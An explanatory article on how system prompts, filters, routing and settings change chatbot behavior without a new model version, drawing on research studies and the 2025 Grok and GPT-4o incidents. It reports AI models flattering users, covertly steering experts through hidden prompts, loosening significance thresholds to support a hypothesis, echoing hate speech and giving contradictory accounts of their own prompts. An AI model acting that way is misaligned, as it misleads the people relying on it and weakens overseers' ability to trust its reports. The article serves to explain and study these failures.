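# How AI products change behavior without a new model version: system prompts, filters and tool settings

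## What shapes a chatbot's answer besides the model's weights?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a software product built around a language model. The model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Changing the weights takes further training or a replacement model. The company surrounds the model with a product layer of prompts, tools, filters, routing, context handling and default settings. The best-known part of this layer is the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Users usually don't see it.

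A company can edit the product layer at any time without changing the model's name, and this can change the chatbot's answers. If a chatbot has become terser since last week, or now refuses a request it used to accept, users can't tell from the name whether the company trained a new model or rewrote part of the system prompt. It therefore helps to distinguish the model, meaning the trained weights, from the system, meaning the whole product that people use. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes between the model, which the company's published rules for behavior cover, and the product, which also includes memory, custom instructions, monitoring and policy enforcement.

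### The path of one question

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot app, "How much ibuprofen can I give my four-year-old?" Before the question reaches the model, the app adds other text around it, often thousands of words.

The app starts from a prompt template, a prompt with blanks that software fills in for each request. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a page with Indonesian labels and English prompt text, shows one with a blank for the current date and time. The parent's prompt therefore changes slightly from Monday to Tuesday, even if nobody at the company has edited the template.

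The model also receives descriptions of its tools, which are programs it can call, such as a web search. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, describes how this works. A message at the start lists the available tools, what each one does and the syntax for calling it. When the model generates a message addressed to the search tool, the software runs the search, adds the results to the conversation and runs the model again. This repeats until the model ends its turn. If the company removes the search tool, the parent gets an answer from the weights alone, whereas before it might have come from the text of a medicine label.

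The app also sends the model the conversation so far. Models accept only a limited amount of text, so ChatGPT truncates very long conversations, keeping the newest and most relevant material. OpenAI notes that the user may not know which parts the model still receives. A parent who mentioned a child's kidney trouble a hundred messages ago may be relying on a sentence the model no longer receives. The provider's software can also insert its own text, called an injected reminder, partway through a conversation.

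A router, the software that decides which model answers a request, may send a question to a model the user didn't choose. Users who pick Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, sometimes get a reply from Claude Opus 5 because Anthropic diverts queries on certain sensitive topics. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to the announcement Anthropic quotes in the Opus 5 prompt.

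The text sent to the model is accompanied by settings. One caps the length of the reply. Another, reasoning effort, controls how much intermediate reasoning the model generates before it answers. Companies can set it low to save time and money or high for difficult work.

The model now produces an answer, but the answer may still not reach the parent. A classifier is a separate model that labels an input or output, for example as harmful, so that the system can block or redirect it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* explains that the company sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and that users experience this as the model refusing, although the refusal comes from the filter. The order of these steps varies by product. *Behold Mythos!* explains that for Fable 5, classifiers check the prompt first, and a flagged prompt is either refused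 or sent to a weaker model.

### A simple expression for behavior

The path can be written in one line:

`reply = F(M(W, I, C, T, S))`

Here W stands for the weights, I for the instructions, C for the context (the conversation, uploaded files and search results), T for the tools and S for the settings. M is the computation that runs the model with all of these, and F is the set of filters on its input and output. If a product uses a router to choose among models, W depends on the request.

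Most chatbots pick tokens with some randomness, so the expression describes a range of likely replies. One odd answer is therefore weak evidence of a change, and a tester has to ask the same question many times. The parts also interact, so an instruction to look up the medicine's label achieves nothing if T contains no search tool.

| Part | Who can change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company that trains the model | Typically weeks or months for new training; restoring an older copy is much quicker |
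| Instructions | The provider, a developer building on the model and, within limits, the user | As fast as someone can edit text |
| Context | The user, by typing or uploading; the provider, through its rules for memory and truncation | With every message |
| Tools | The provider or developer; users can switch some on and off | With a software update or a toggle |
| Settings | The provider sets defaults; developers and some users can override them | From the next request |
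| Filters and routing | Mostly the provider | Quickly for a threshold or rule; a new classifier needs its own training |

Instructions stand out because they are easy to change and anyone can read them. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) reviewed 287 papers on system-level instructions. Many of the papers praise the ability to adjust a model's constraints without retraining it. Others warn that the effects of an edit are hard to predict, so people who write prompts work largely by trial and error. The best-known example of instructions going wrong is xAI's trouble with its chatbot Grok in 2025.

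### One model, two prompts

In an invented example, two companies build family health assistants on the same model, with identical weights, tools and settings. The first company's system prompt says: "Answer health questions directly and give typical figures." The second's says: "Never state a children's dose from memory. Ask for the child's weight and refer the parent to the label." When the parent asks about ibuprofen, the first assistant gives a number of milligrams and an interval, while the second asks what the child weighs and refers the parent to the packaging. A tester who recorded only the model's name would have two conflicting results and no way to explain the difference.

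Anthropic lists three dated system prompts for the same model, Claude Opus 5, from 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. The October prompt added a section on medicines. When a parent asks about an over-the-counter medicine for a child, the model should find the product's label by web search, and if it can't, it should give no number from memory. The November prompt added a long passage on helping people decide how to vote. The published prompts show that the instructions changed, but they include no measurements of replies, so the size of the effect on answers remains unknown.

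### Which instruction wins

Several parties write instructions for the same conversation, and those instructions sometimes conflict. The provider sets rules for all its products. A developer who uses the model through an API (an interface for sending it requests from other software) adds more, and the user then makes a request. Neumann and colleagues call the result a prompt stack and point out that the people who write one layer often can't see the others.

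OpenAI ranks the sources. From highest to lowest, the levels of authority in the *Model Spec* are:

1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec itself, which no message can override.
2. System: OpenAI's other rules, which can vary by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from the API customer.
4. User: requests from the person in the conversation.
5. Guideline: defaults that give way even to a hint. A user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.
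6. No authority: tool outputs, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages.

When instructions conflict, the higher-ranked one takes precedence, or the later one if both have the same rank. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) illustrates this with a math tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer, but the user politely asks for just the solution to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. A model that respects the ranking starts factoring the equation with the user and leaves the last step unfinished.

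The model receives all messages as one sequence of tokens, with labels that mark who wrote what. Nothing in this format forces the model to favor one source over another, so that behavior has to come from its weights. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) compared the models of its day to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed that models should defer to the more privileged source in a conflict. Developers train models to do this, which is also why the ranking has few levels. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that models learn a small, fixed set of role labels, fewer than five, and may not generalize to more.

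*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset OpenAI uses to train models to follow higher-ranking instructions when instructions conflict. Each exercise contains a simple instruction from a high-ranking role, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No", and a message from a lower-ranking role that tries to get the model to break it. The model writes a reply, a short program checks whether the reply obeys the higher-ranking instruction, and training rewards the replies that pass. OpenAI reports that a small model's score rose from 0.83 to 0.95 on one of its internal tests of conflicts between developer and user. The score on conflicts between system and developer stayed at 0.86, and a measure of how much evaluators preferred the model's replies fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

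When instructions conflict, a model tends to follow the higher-ranking one. But several of the papers that Neumann and colleagues reviewed found that models resolved these conflicts with only moderate accuracy, and one found that models followed the lower-ranking instruction more reliably than the higher-ranking one.

The ranking matters for unannounced changes because the provider's instructions outrank the developer's, and the developer may not be able to see them. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one. When he added his own system prompt, "speak french", he got the same date in French, so his prompt had joined a hidden one without replacing it. In February 2026, a developer described a resulting problem on OpenAI's forum, in a post titled *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*.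 The developer instructed four models to behave as though it were 6 February. Three complied, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, with the explanation that it was following the system message. Two models from the same company therefore handled the same conflict differently, though the post gives only one reply from each model.

### What providers use system prompts for

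Much of the text in a system prompt is plain information. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that the prompt in its Claude apps supplies up-to-date facts, such as the company's current models and products, and encourages certain behaviors, such as discussing topics factually and objectively. Another version of the page gives the current date as an example of the information and formatting computer code as an example of the behavior. Updates to this prompt don't apply to the API.

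These facts are necessary because the product stays on sale after the model's training data ends. Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, yet the prompt in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* lists Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the following November. Such facts can also become unnecessary. Willison (2026) compared the prompts of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and found that the newer prompt no longer had a clarification about the Trump presidency, because the newer model's training data covered it.

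The Opus 5 prompt contains an example of both uses. Anthropic released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later it suspended access to both to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. Opus 5 has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May, so without help it could easily tell a user who had lost access in June that none of this happened. Anthropic therefore put the dates into the prompt and noted there that the model has no other source for them.

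Besides giving the dates, the notice instructs the model to confirm the suspension matter-of-factly, treat the export controls like any other current political topic, give a fair account without personal opinions, and check for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026) thought the notice was meant to prevent wrong answers about the episode. That seems right, but the company was also deciding how its product would discuss a dispute it was involved in. The notice already appears in the earliest of the three dated prompts for Opus 5, so there is no earlier version to compare it with.

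### What counts as an unversioned change

An unversioned change is a change in behavior with no new public version name, no new identifier and no dated public record. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2, which received a new name, a new identifier for developers (claude-fable-5-2) and an entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The prompt edit for Opus 5 has the same date, but Opus 5 kept its name and identifier, so a developer's or journalist's note that "Claude Opus 5" said something would not show which prompt was in use. The edit is not an unversioned change, because a dated copy of the prompt is public. However, Anthropic publishes only one version of the core prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search off. If Anthropic edits the versions for other chats without announcing it anywhere, and the answers change, that is an unversioned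 change. Documents about a model seldom record such edits to the system around it.

A weight update under an old name, which changes W in the expression above, is a different event, although users may notice the same symptom. Some names are designed to work this way. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* explains that the API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" always points to the newest ChatGPT model.

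Changes to a model's weights and to its system prompt can also overlap. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company shipped an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI first edited the system prompt, as an employee announced at the time, then began restoring an earlier version of the model on 28 April. In *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the two prompts and blamed the old wording, which included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone. OpenAI later blamed the model update. Both the weights and the system prompt had changed within a few days, but the app called the model GPT-4o throughout.

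## How far can instructions change a model that stays the same?

Researchers can test the effect of instructions (I in the expression above) by changing only them and holding the weights, tools and settings fixed. If the replies differ consistently, the instructions caused the difference. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found large effects on viewpoint and advice, and on some verdicts that had a right answer. They also found that clearer instructions weakened some habits from training but did not remove them.

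### The same fact in two places

Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Position is Power*, tested whether it matters where in the prompt a fact about the user appears. They used a large and a small commercial model from 2024 from each of three companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B from Google DeepMind. The facts were memberships in 50 groups, such as socialists, Muslims, union leaders and people with chronic illnesses. In one condition, the system prompt identified the user as a member of the group. In the other, the user message did this in a sentence beginning "I am", and the system prompt contained only a stock line about being a helpful assistant.

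In the first task, each model wrote 200 words about every one of the 50 groups, for every kind of user. A separate model, trained to rate the sentiment of text, scored how negative each description was, from 0 to 1. The researchers then calculated how much the description of a group depended on the audience:

`B(j) = max s(i, j) − min s(i, j)`

Here s(i, j) is the negativity of the description of group j when the user belongs to group i, and the maximum and minimum are taken over all user groups. If a model's description of centrists scored 0.7 for the user group that got the harshest version and 0.2 for the one that got the kindest, B for centrists would be 0.5. A model that described centrists the same way to everyone would score 0. The team averaged B over all the described groups, then subtracted the user-message average from the system-prompt average.

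| Company | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.062 | 0.197 |

For every model except GPT-4o mini, descriptions depended more on the audience when the system prompt named it than when the user's message did, and this difference was bigger for the large models than the small ones. It was largest for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, the model wrote that centrists claim to be moderate but preserve an order that exploits workers. For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists lack the courage to stand up for the nation's values. When the same two users introduced themselves in the message, they got almost the same bland paragraph about people who draw on ideas from left and right.

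In the second task, the models ranked four cases by priority in 40 invented scenarios, such as the allocation of donor organs. The user was not one of the cases, so the user's identity should not have affected the rankings. The researchers compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in the opposite order. When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the organ patients A, C, B, D and explained its choice in an imitation of dialect. When the user message gave the same information, the model ranked them A, B, C, D. The two rankings differ on one of the six possible pairs, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

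Compared with the rankings each model gave without any information about the user, the system prompt caused a larger shift than the user message in five of the six models, all except Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the pattern was less regular than in the first task. When the prompts only hinted at an identity through tastes and habits, the user message shifted the larger models' rankings more.

The comparison is also less clean than the paper's title suggests. The system-prompt version included an instruction to answer in a way "that stays true to the nature of this identity", but the user-message version did not. Some of the difference probably comes from that instruction rather than the placement. B also depends on the two most extreme audiences out of 50, so a few odd replies could shift it. The figures are good evidence that a sentence or two in the system prompt can change how a model describes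 people, but weaker evidence that position alone does.

### Advice with a hidden lean

A reader who sees both descriptions of centrists side by side will notice the slant, but most users see only one. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied professionals in that situation. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), which presents the study, says people usually assume that an expert who hands work to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. The researchers wanted to know whether that is true.

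The participants were 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour analyzing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. The data described a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory program for its members. Participants had to estimate the program's effect and then recommend expanding or closing it.

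*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices from the study that they faced on the way to the recommendation, each with two defensible options. They could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. They could compare the farms' results at one level, with statistical adjustments, or how the results changed over time. They could assess all members or only the enrolled farms, and they could count every farm equally or weight farms by production.

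For each of these choices, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor, and a hidden system prompt instructed the agent to favor it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, the prompt also instructed the agent to stay honest, not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

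Participants chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions. If the agent had had no influence, they would have chosen its option about half the time, because a coin flip determined which option it favored. Participants therefore chose a given option about 86% of the time when the agent favored it and about 14% of the time when the agent favored the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

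The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller direct effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the four earlier choices affected the result that the recommendation was based on. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the leans on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

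None of the participants suspected that someone had set the agent's position. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated its arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as the rest.

If a company edited a system prompt so that its agent favored different methods, user complaints would be a poor way to detect the change, because each option is defensible and the arguments for it are honest. KIberblick adds that a review that looks only for errors would also miss this influence, because the decision contains no error.

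Timing may explain part of the effect. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one, and many participants probably had no view yet. In 39%, participants neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgments toward it. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other one.

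The researchers also ran the agent without an assigned side, and it picked the same five options in 91% of the runs. So the agent would not have been neutral without the hidden instruction. This result also shows how easily the instruction worked. A coin flip decided the assigned side, so the instruction set the agent against its usual choice about half the time, and participants still mostly followed the agent.

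The study was limited to one task and synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Lasser (2026) points out in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* that the task had low stakes and little to do with values. Lasser suspects that people are harder to sway when a task matters to them or when the lean conflicts with their own. That seems plausible for a question like abortion or a friend's cancer treatment, but much professional work consists of technical choices like the ones in the study.

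### One hedged sentence

The farming study had no wrong options. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested whether a system prompt can also push a model away from a correct answer. The model judged from a record of another AI agent's work whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers noted the verdict, added a remark to the system prompt suggesting the opposite, and asked again. In the mild version, the remark's writer admitted to only skimming the work and thought that the agent "might not have fully completed the task."

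With this remark in the prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 reversed 141 of its 352 initially correct verdicts, or 40%, with rates between 36% and 48% on the four datasets. The remark also contradicted its 127 initially wrong verdicts, and the model corrected 83 of them, or 65%. It reversed wrong verdicts more often than correct ones, so it did not simply obey the remark. Accuracy still fell on all four datasets. It dropped from 74% to 57% on tasks with the database program Postgres, and from 63% to 54% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks.

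Those figures apply when the remark contradicts every verdict, right or wrong. If the remark appeared only where the judge had been right, accuracy on the Postgres tasks would fall to 39%. Few companies would deliberately put such a remark in a system prompt, but many prompts contain background notes, and a note added for information can evidently act as a hint about the answer.

Models differ in how readily they give way to pressure. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) had models make an estimate for a financial audit. A challenger, such as a colleague, a chief financial officer or an external reviewer, then told them the figure was too high or too low. GPT-6 Astra changed its estimate in none of the cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11%, the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 in 72%, and Google's Gemma 4 31B in 97%.

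The reasoning setting also mattered. GPT-6 Sol gave way in 22% of cases with reasoning switched off and in 12% with it set to low. The pressure in this experiment came from challengers, not a system prompt, so the figures can't be compared directly with those for the judge. But they suggest that the same edit could have a large effect on one model and none on another, including a larger model from the same company.

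### Habits that survive instructions

Models sometimes fail to follow an instruction even when nothing conflicts with it. In experiments by Neumann and colleagues, the system prompt plainly described the user, yet some replies opened as though the description applied to the model, with phrases such as "as someone living with a chronic condition". This happened mostly in the smaller models. An accompanying sentence about staying true to the identity may have unintentionally encouraged the mistake.

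There is less evidence on long conversations. Neumann and colleagues tested only single requests, but they cite earlier research in which models struggled to follow complex constraints, particularly in longer dialogues. A plausible reason is that the system prompt stays at the beginning while the text after it keeps growing. Finding out how quickly the system prompt's effect fades, and whether the newest models still have this problem, would require tests that repeat one request at different points in a long conversation.

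Instructions have to work against some habits that come from training. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave the Chinese model GLM-5.2 medical data and had it judge whether an exposure raised the incidence of a disease. The evidence was the same in every run, but the exposure was a vaccine in some and alcohol in others. With a neutral prompt, the model judged that alcohol raised the incidence in 100% of its runs and that the vaccine did in 12%.

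The model could reach different conclusions because it could choose which variables to adjust for. Some of them come after the exposure and can carry part of its effect, so adjusting for them can hide the harm. The researchers therefore clarified the instructions, first by specifying that the analysis should estimate the total effect of the exposure, then by also identifying which variables came after it. The share of vaccine runs that found harm rose from 12% to 28% and then to 46%, while the share for alcohol stayed at 100%. The gap shrank from 88 points to 72 and then to 54.

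The two clarifications made a substantial difference, but more than half of the original gap remained. A blunter instruction, such as a ban on adjusting for later variables, might have closed more of it. People can only write such an instruction if they already know about the problem, which limits how far prompts can correct trained habits in practice.

Trained preferences can also affect a model's advice on subjects that its system prompt doesn't mention. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an experiment in which five models showed consistent preferences among entities. All five gave simulated users donation advice that matched those preferences, and they refused requests more often when the requests involved entities they ranked lower. The preferences made almost no difference on a test of factual questions. Two models were more accurate for entities they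 preferred, by less than one percentage point, one was less accurate for them, and two showed no significant relationship.

### The repair of GPT-4o

Training for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users, and OpenAI had to correct this in a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI says it first edited the system prompt, late on the Sunday night after the release, to reduce much of the harm quickly. It began rolling back the model the next day, and the rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

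OpenAI traced the fault to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal (a score the model is trained to increase) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update passed the company's tests, and the small group of users who tried it first liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update.

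At the time, an OpenAI employee gave a different explanation. In a message that Willison (2025) quotes, Aidan McLaughlin wrote that the company had launched with a system message "that had unintended behavior effects" and had found an antidote. OpenAI's detailed account of 2 May does not list the system prompt among the causes, and Willison described the system prompt edit as a temporary fix. The two explanations are compatible, because an instruction to adapt to the user's tone could have worsened a trained tendency to flatter. Deleting the instruction would then have helped without removing the tendency.

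How much the prompt edit helped is unknown, because OpenAI published no measurements of it and the new prompt ran with the faulty weights for only a day or two before the rollback was complete. The company evidently did not consider the edit sufficient, since it replaced the weights anyway. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to refine both its training techniques and its system prompts. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, complained of a similar limit a few months later, saying that work on Grok's system prompt could not make up for problems in the underlying model.

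Written rules had not prevented the flattery either, and training had rewarded agreeable answers despite them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec has an entire section against sycophancy.

### Estimates and conclusions

In most of these experiments, it is hard to tell which part of a model's work the instruction changed. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) examined the parts separately. Coding agents tested a hypothesis on data, and in one condition, called Confirmatory, the prompt pushed the agents toward a verdict supporting the hypothesis.

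The statistical estimates barely changed, but one agent's written conclusions shifted almost completely toward supporting the hypothesis. Its research plans became less explicit, which left more room to interpret the results afterwards. In one run it loosened its significance threshold to accept a result with p = 0.10, above the conventional 0.05 cutoff. Someone who checked only the estimates would have thought the Confirmatory prompt did almost nothing.

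Instructions easily change a model's tone, its viewpoint, its choice among defensible options and the conclusion it draws from a result. In at least some models, a single sentence can make a correct judgment wrong. Instructions had little effect on the numbers the agents calculated from data, and they only partly changed strong habits from training, such as GLM-5.2's different treatment of vaccines and alcohol. An edit can also have effects its writer didn't intend. In spring 2026, a line in Claude Code's system prompt that limited the length of its replies made it worse at programming.

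## What happened when Grok's instructions were changed?

xAI's chatbot Grok runs both in its own app and on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns. On X, users tag @grok in a post, often to ask whether a claim is true. The bot answers in public, often in under 450 characters, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Three times in 2025, xAI said that a change to the bot's instructions had caused replies the company did not want. Anyone could read the replies, so outsiders could usually establish what Grok had posted and when. On who had changed the instructions, and why, they had little besides xAI's word.

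### February 2025: sources to ignore

Within days of Grok 3's release in February 2025, some users asked the bot who spread the most misinformation on X and asked to see how it reached its answer. They found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, confirmed that the line had been in the system prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his explanation that an employee had added the line, thinking it would help, without asking anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out. He didn't say when the line was added or removed, so it is unclear how long it was live.

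The instruction worked poorly even while it was in the prompt. In *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, Jones of Euronews describes an archived conversation in which Grok disclosed the instruction and still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation. When the Euronews fact-checkers asked the question again after the fix, Grok named Musk without qualification.

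The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports instead that Grok's answers to such questions stayed softer after xAI deleted the line. In tests in April, the bot also no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training. When someone called for openness about those too, Babuschkin replied "Good point." The April tests are weak evidence of a hidden control, because Grok also uses search results, which change from day to day, and its replies vary by chance.

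Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the system working, since xAI did not hide its prompts and users had caught the problem. Users did find the line that way, but only because they happened to ask. xAI had no check that stopped one employee from adding a line that protected the company's owner.

### May 2025: "white genocide"

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok replied to unrelated questions by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk had often amplified. When a baseball podcast asked about the player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok gave a figure and then discussed farm attacks and the song "Kill the Boer". Another user asked about a pitcher's pay, and Grok's reply didn't mention baseball. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, first documented the pattern, and CNBC and Gizmodo independently confirmed it.

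Before xAI gave an explanation, two computer scientists guessed the cause from Grok's replies. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta reasons that a subtler change to the model's weights would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. Because Grok raised one subject everywhere, it looked to him as if xAI had put a block of text in front of every request. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but named two alternatives. Extra training could have gone wrong and made the model apply a new pattern far too widely, or xAI could have amplified a concept inside the model, as Anthropic did on purpose in 2024 with a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge.

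xAI's statement came late on Thursday and supported the guess about the prompt. At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, the company said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI published neither the person's name nor the wording. It also gave no end time. 404 Media describes the replies as lasting all afternoon, so the instruction had probably been live for hours before it drew much attention. By the time of the statement, someone had deleted many of the replies, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes.

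Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists what xAI promised to do about it:

- The company would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks so that employees could not edit the prompt without review. Whoever made the May change had got around the existing review.
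- It would set up a team, on duty around the clock, to deal with bad answers that automated systems miss.

xAI began publishing prompts within days. One of them told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, an article in The Verge. The same phrase turned up again in July, in text that xAI said it had retired.

### Grok's answers about its own prompt

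In May, Grok's statements about its instructions contradicted each other. In several replies it claimed to have instructions to treat "white genocide" as real, and it gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the change. But when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, it said it had not. Euronews also got contradictory answers in February, when Grok first denied ever having had an instruction to ignore critics of Musk, then described the episode as "a blip".

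A model answers questions about its prompt the way it answers any others, by generating likely text. If the prompt is in its current input, the model can copy it, sometimes accurately. It can also make up a convincing one, especially when the question hints at what the prompt contains. It has no record of earlier prompts or who edited them, so it can describe past events only from its current input, which may include news stories about Grok it has just found by searching. A provider can also instruct a model to keep its prompt secret. Platformer advised against trusting the text that Tufekci received, because all chatbots make things up.

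These statements are stronger evidence when different users get identical wording in separate conversations, or when the company confirms it, as Babuschkin did in February. Text taken from the product's own software is stronger still, because a model could not have made it up in reply to a question. 404 Media's *Grok exposes underlying prompts for its AI personas* reports that Grok's website exposed the prompts for a range of characters, including one written to convince users of conspiracy theories.

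In May 2025, a day after the "white genocide" posts, Grok expressed doubt that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, saying that people can manipulate numbers for political purposes. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI attributed this reply to the same unauthorized change. However, The Decoder had no clarification from xAI by 19 May, and the headlines in Czopek's list of sources credit the explanation to Grok. The Decoder thought the link was possible because the text that Grok gave Tufekci included a general instruction to be skeptical of "mainstream narratives". That is plausible, but Grok may have invented the text.

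### July 2025: a public edit and a hidden one

In early July, Grok received two sets of new instructions within about 31 hours of each other. Only one set was public, and many early reports treated it as the only change.

| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday, 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "improved @Grok significantly" |
| Sunday, 6 July, 7:01 pm | xAI publishes a prompt edit with a line on "politically incorrect" claims |
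| Tuesday, 8 July, about 2 am | A code update starts adding old instructions to the bot's prompt |
| Tuesday, 8 July, about 6:13 pm | xAI switches the bot off on X |
| Tuesday, 8 July, time unknown | xAI deletes the "politically incorrect" line |
| Wednesday, 9 July | Musk says Grok was too compliant; xAI releases Grok 4 |
| Saturday, 12 July | xAI publishes its explanation; Musk blames the underlying model |
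| Tuesday, 15 July | xAI restores an earlier prompt that allows "politically incorrect" answers |

The public edit instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased, and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could substantiate them. The Verge described the edit the next day in *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, linked it to complaints that Grok had moved to the right. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental".

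The tilt seems to have begun earlier. On 6 July TechCrunch published *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025), which quotes Grok's claim that Jewish executives dominate the big studios and that critics link this to progressive themes in films. The code update can't have caused those replies, because it went live more than a day later. The public edit may also have come too late to cause them, unless xAI changed the live prompt before publishing the new text.

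On Tuesday, 8 July, the replies became much worse. Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic stereotypes. According to xAI's account, which appears in full on the Dutch page *Groks instructies*, the company had updated code that prepares the bot's input before the model runs at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday. The update unexpectedly appended a block of instructions that xAI had stopped using, and stayed live for 16 hours.

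Much of the block was harmless, such as an instruction to reply in the language of the post. To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, tests that remove parts of a prompt to see which ones produce the behavior. It blamed three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct." Another instructed it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last instructed it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

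### How users' tone reached the bot

On X, Grok's input includes the post it is answering and earlier posts in the thread, which it normally needs only to understand the question. The appended lines also told Grok to match the style of those posts. If a thread contained hate speech, a reply that reflected its tone would contain some too, and xAI says the lines led Grok to prioritize agreeing with earlier posts over answering responsibly or refusing. Training a model to rank the provider's instructions above users' text would not have helped, because the provider's own instruction was to match the users' text.

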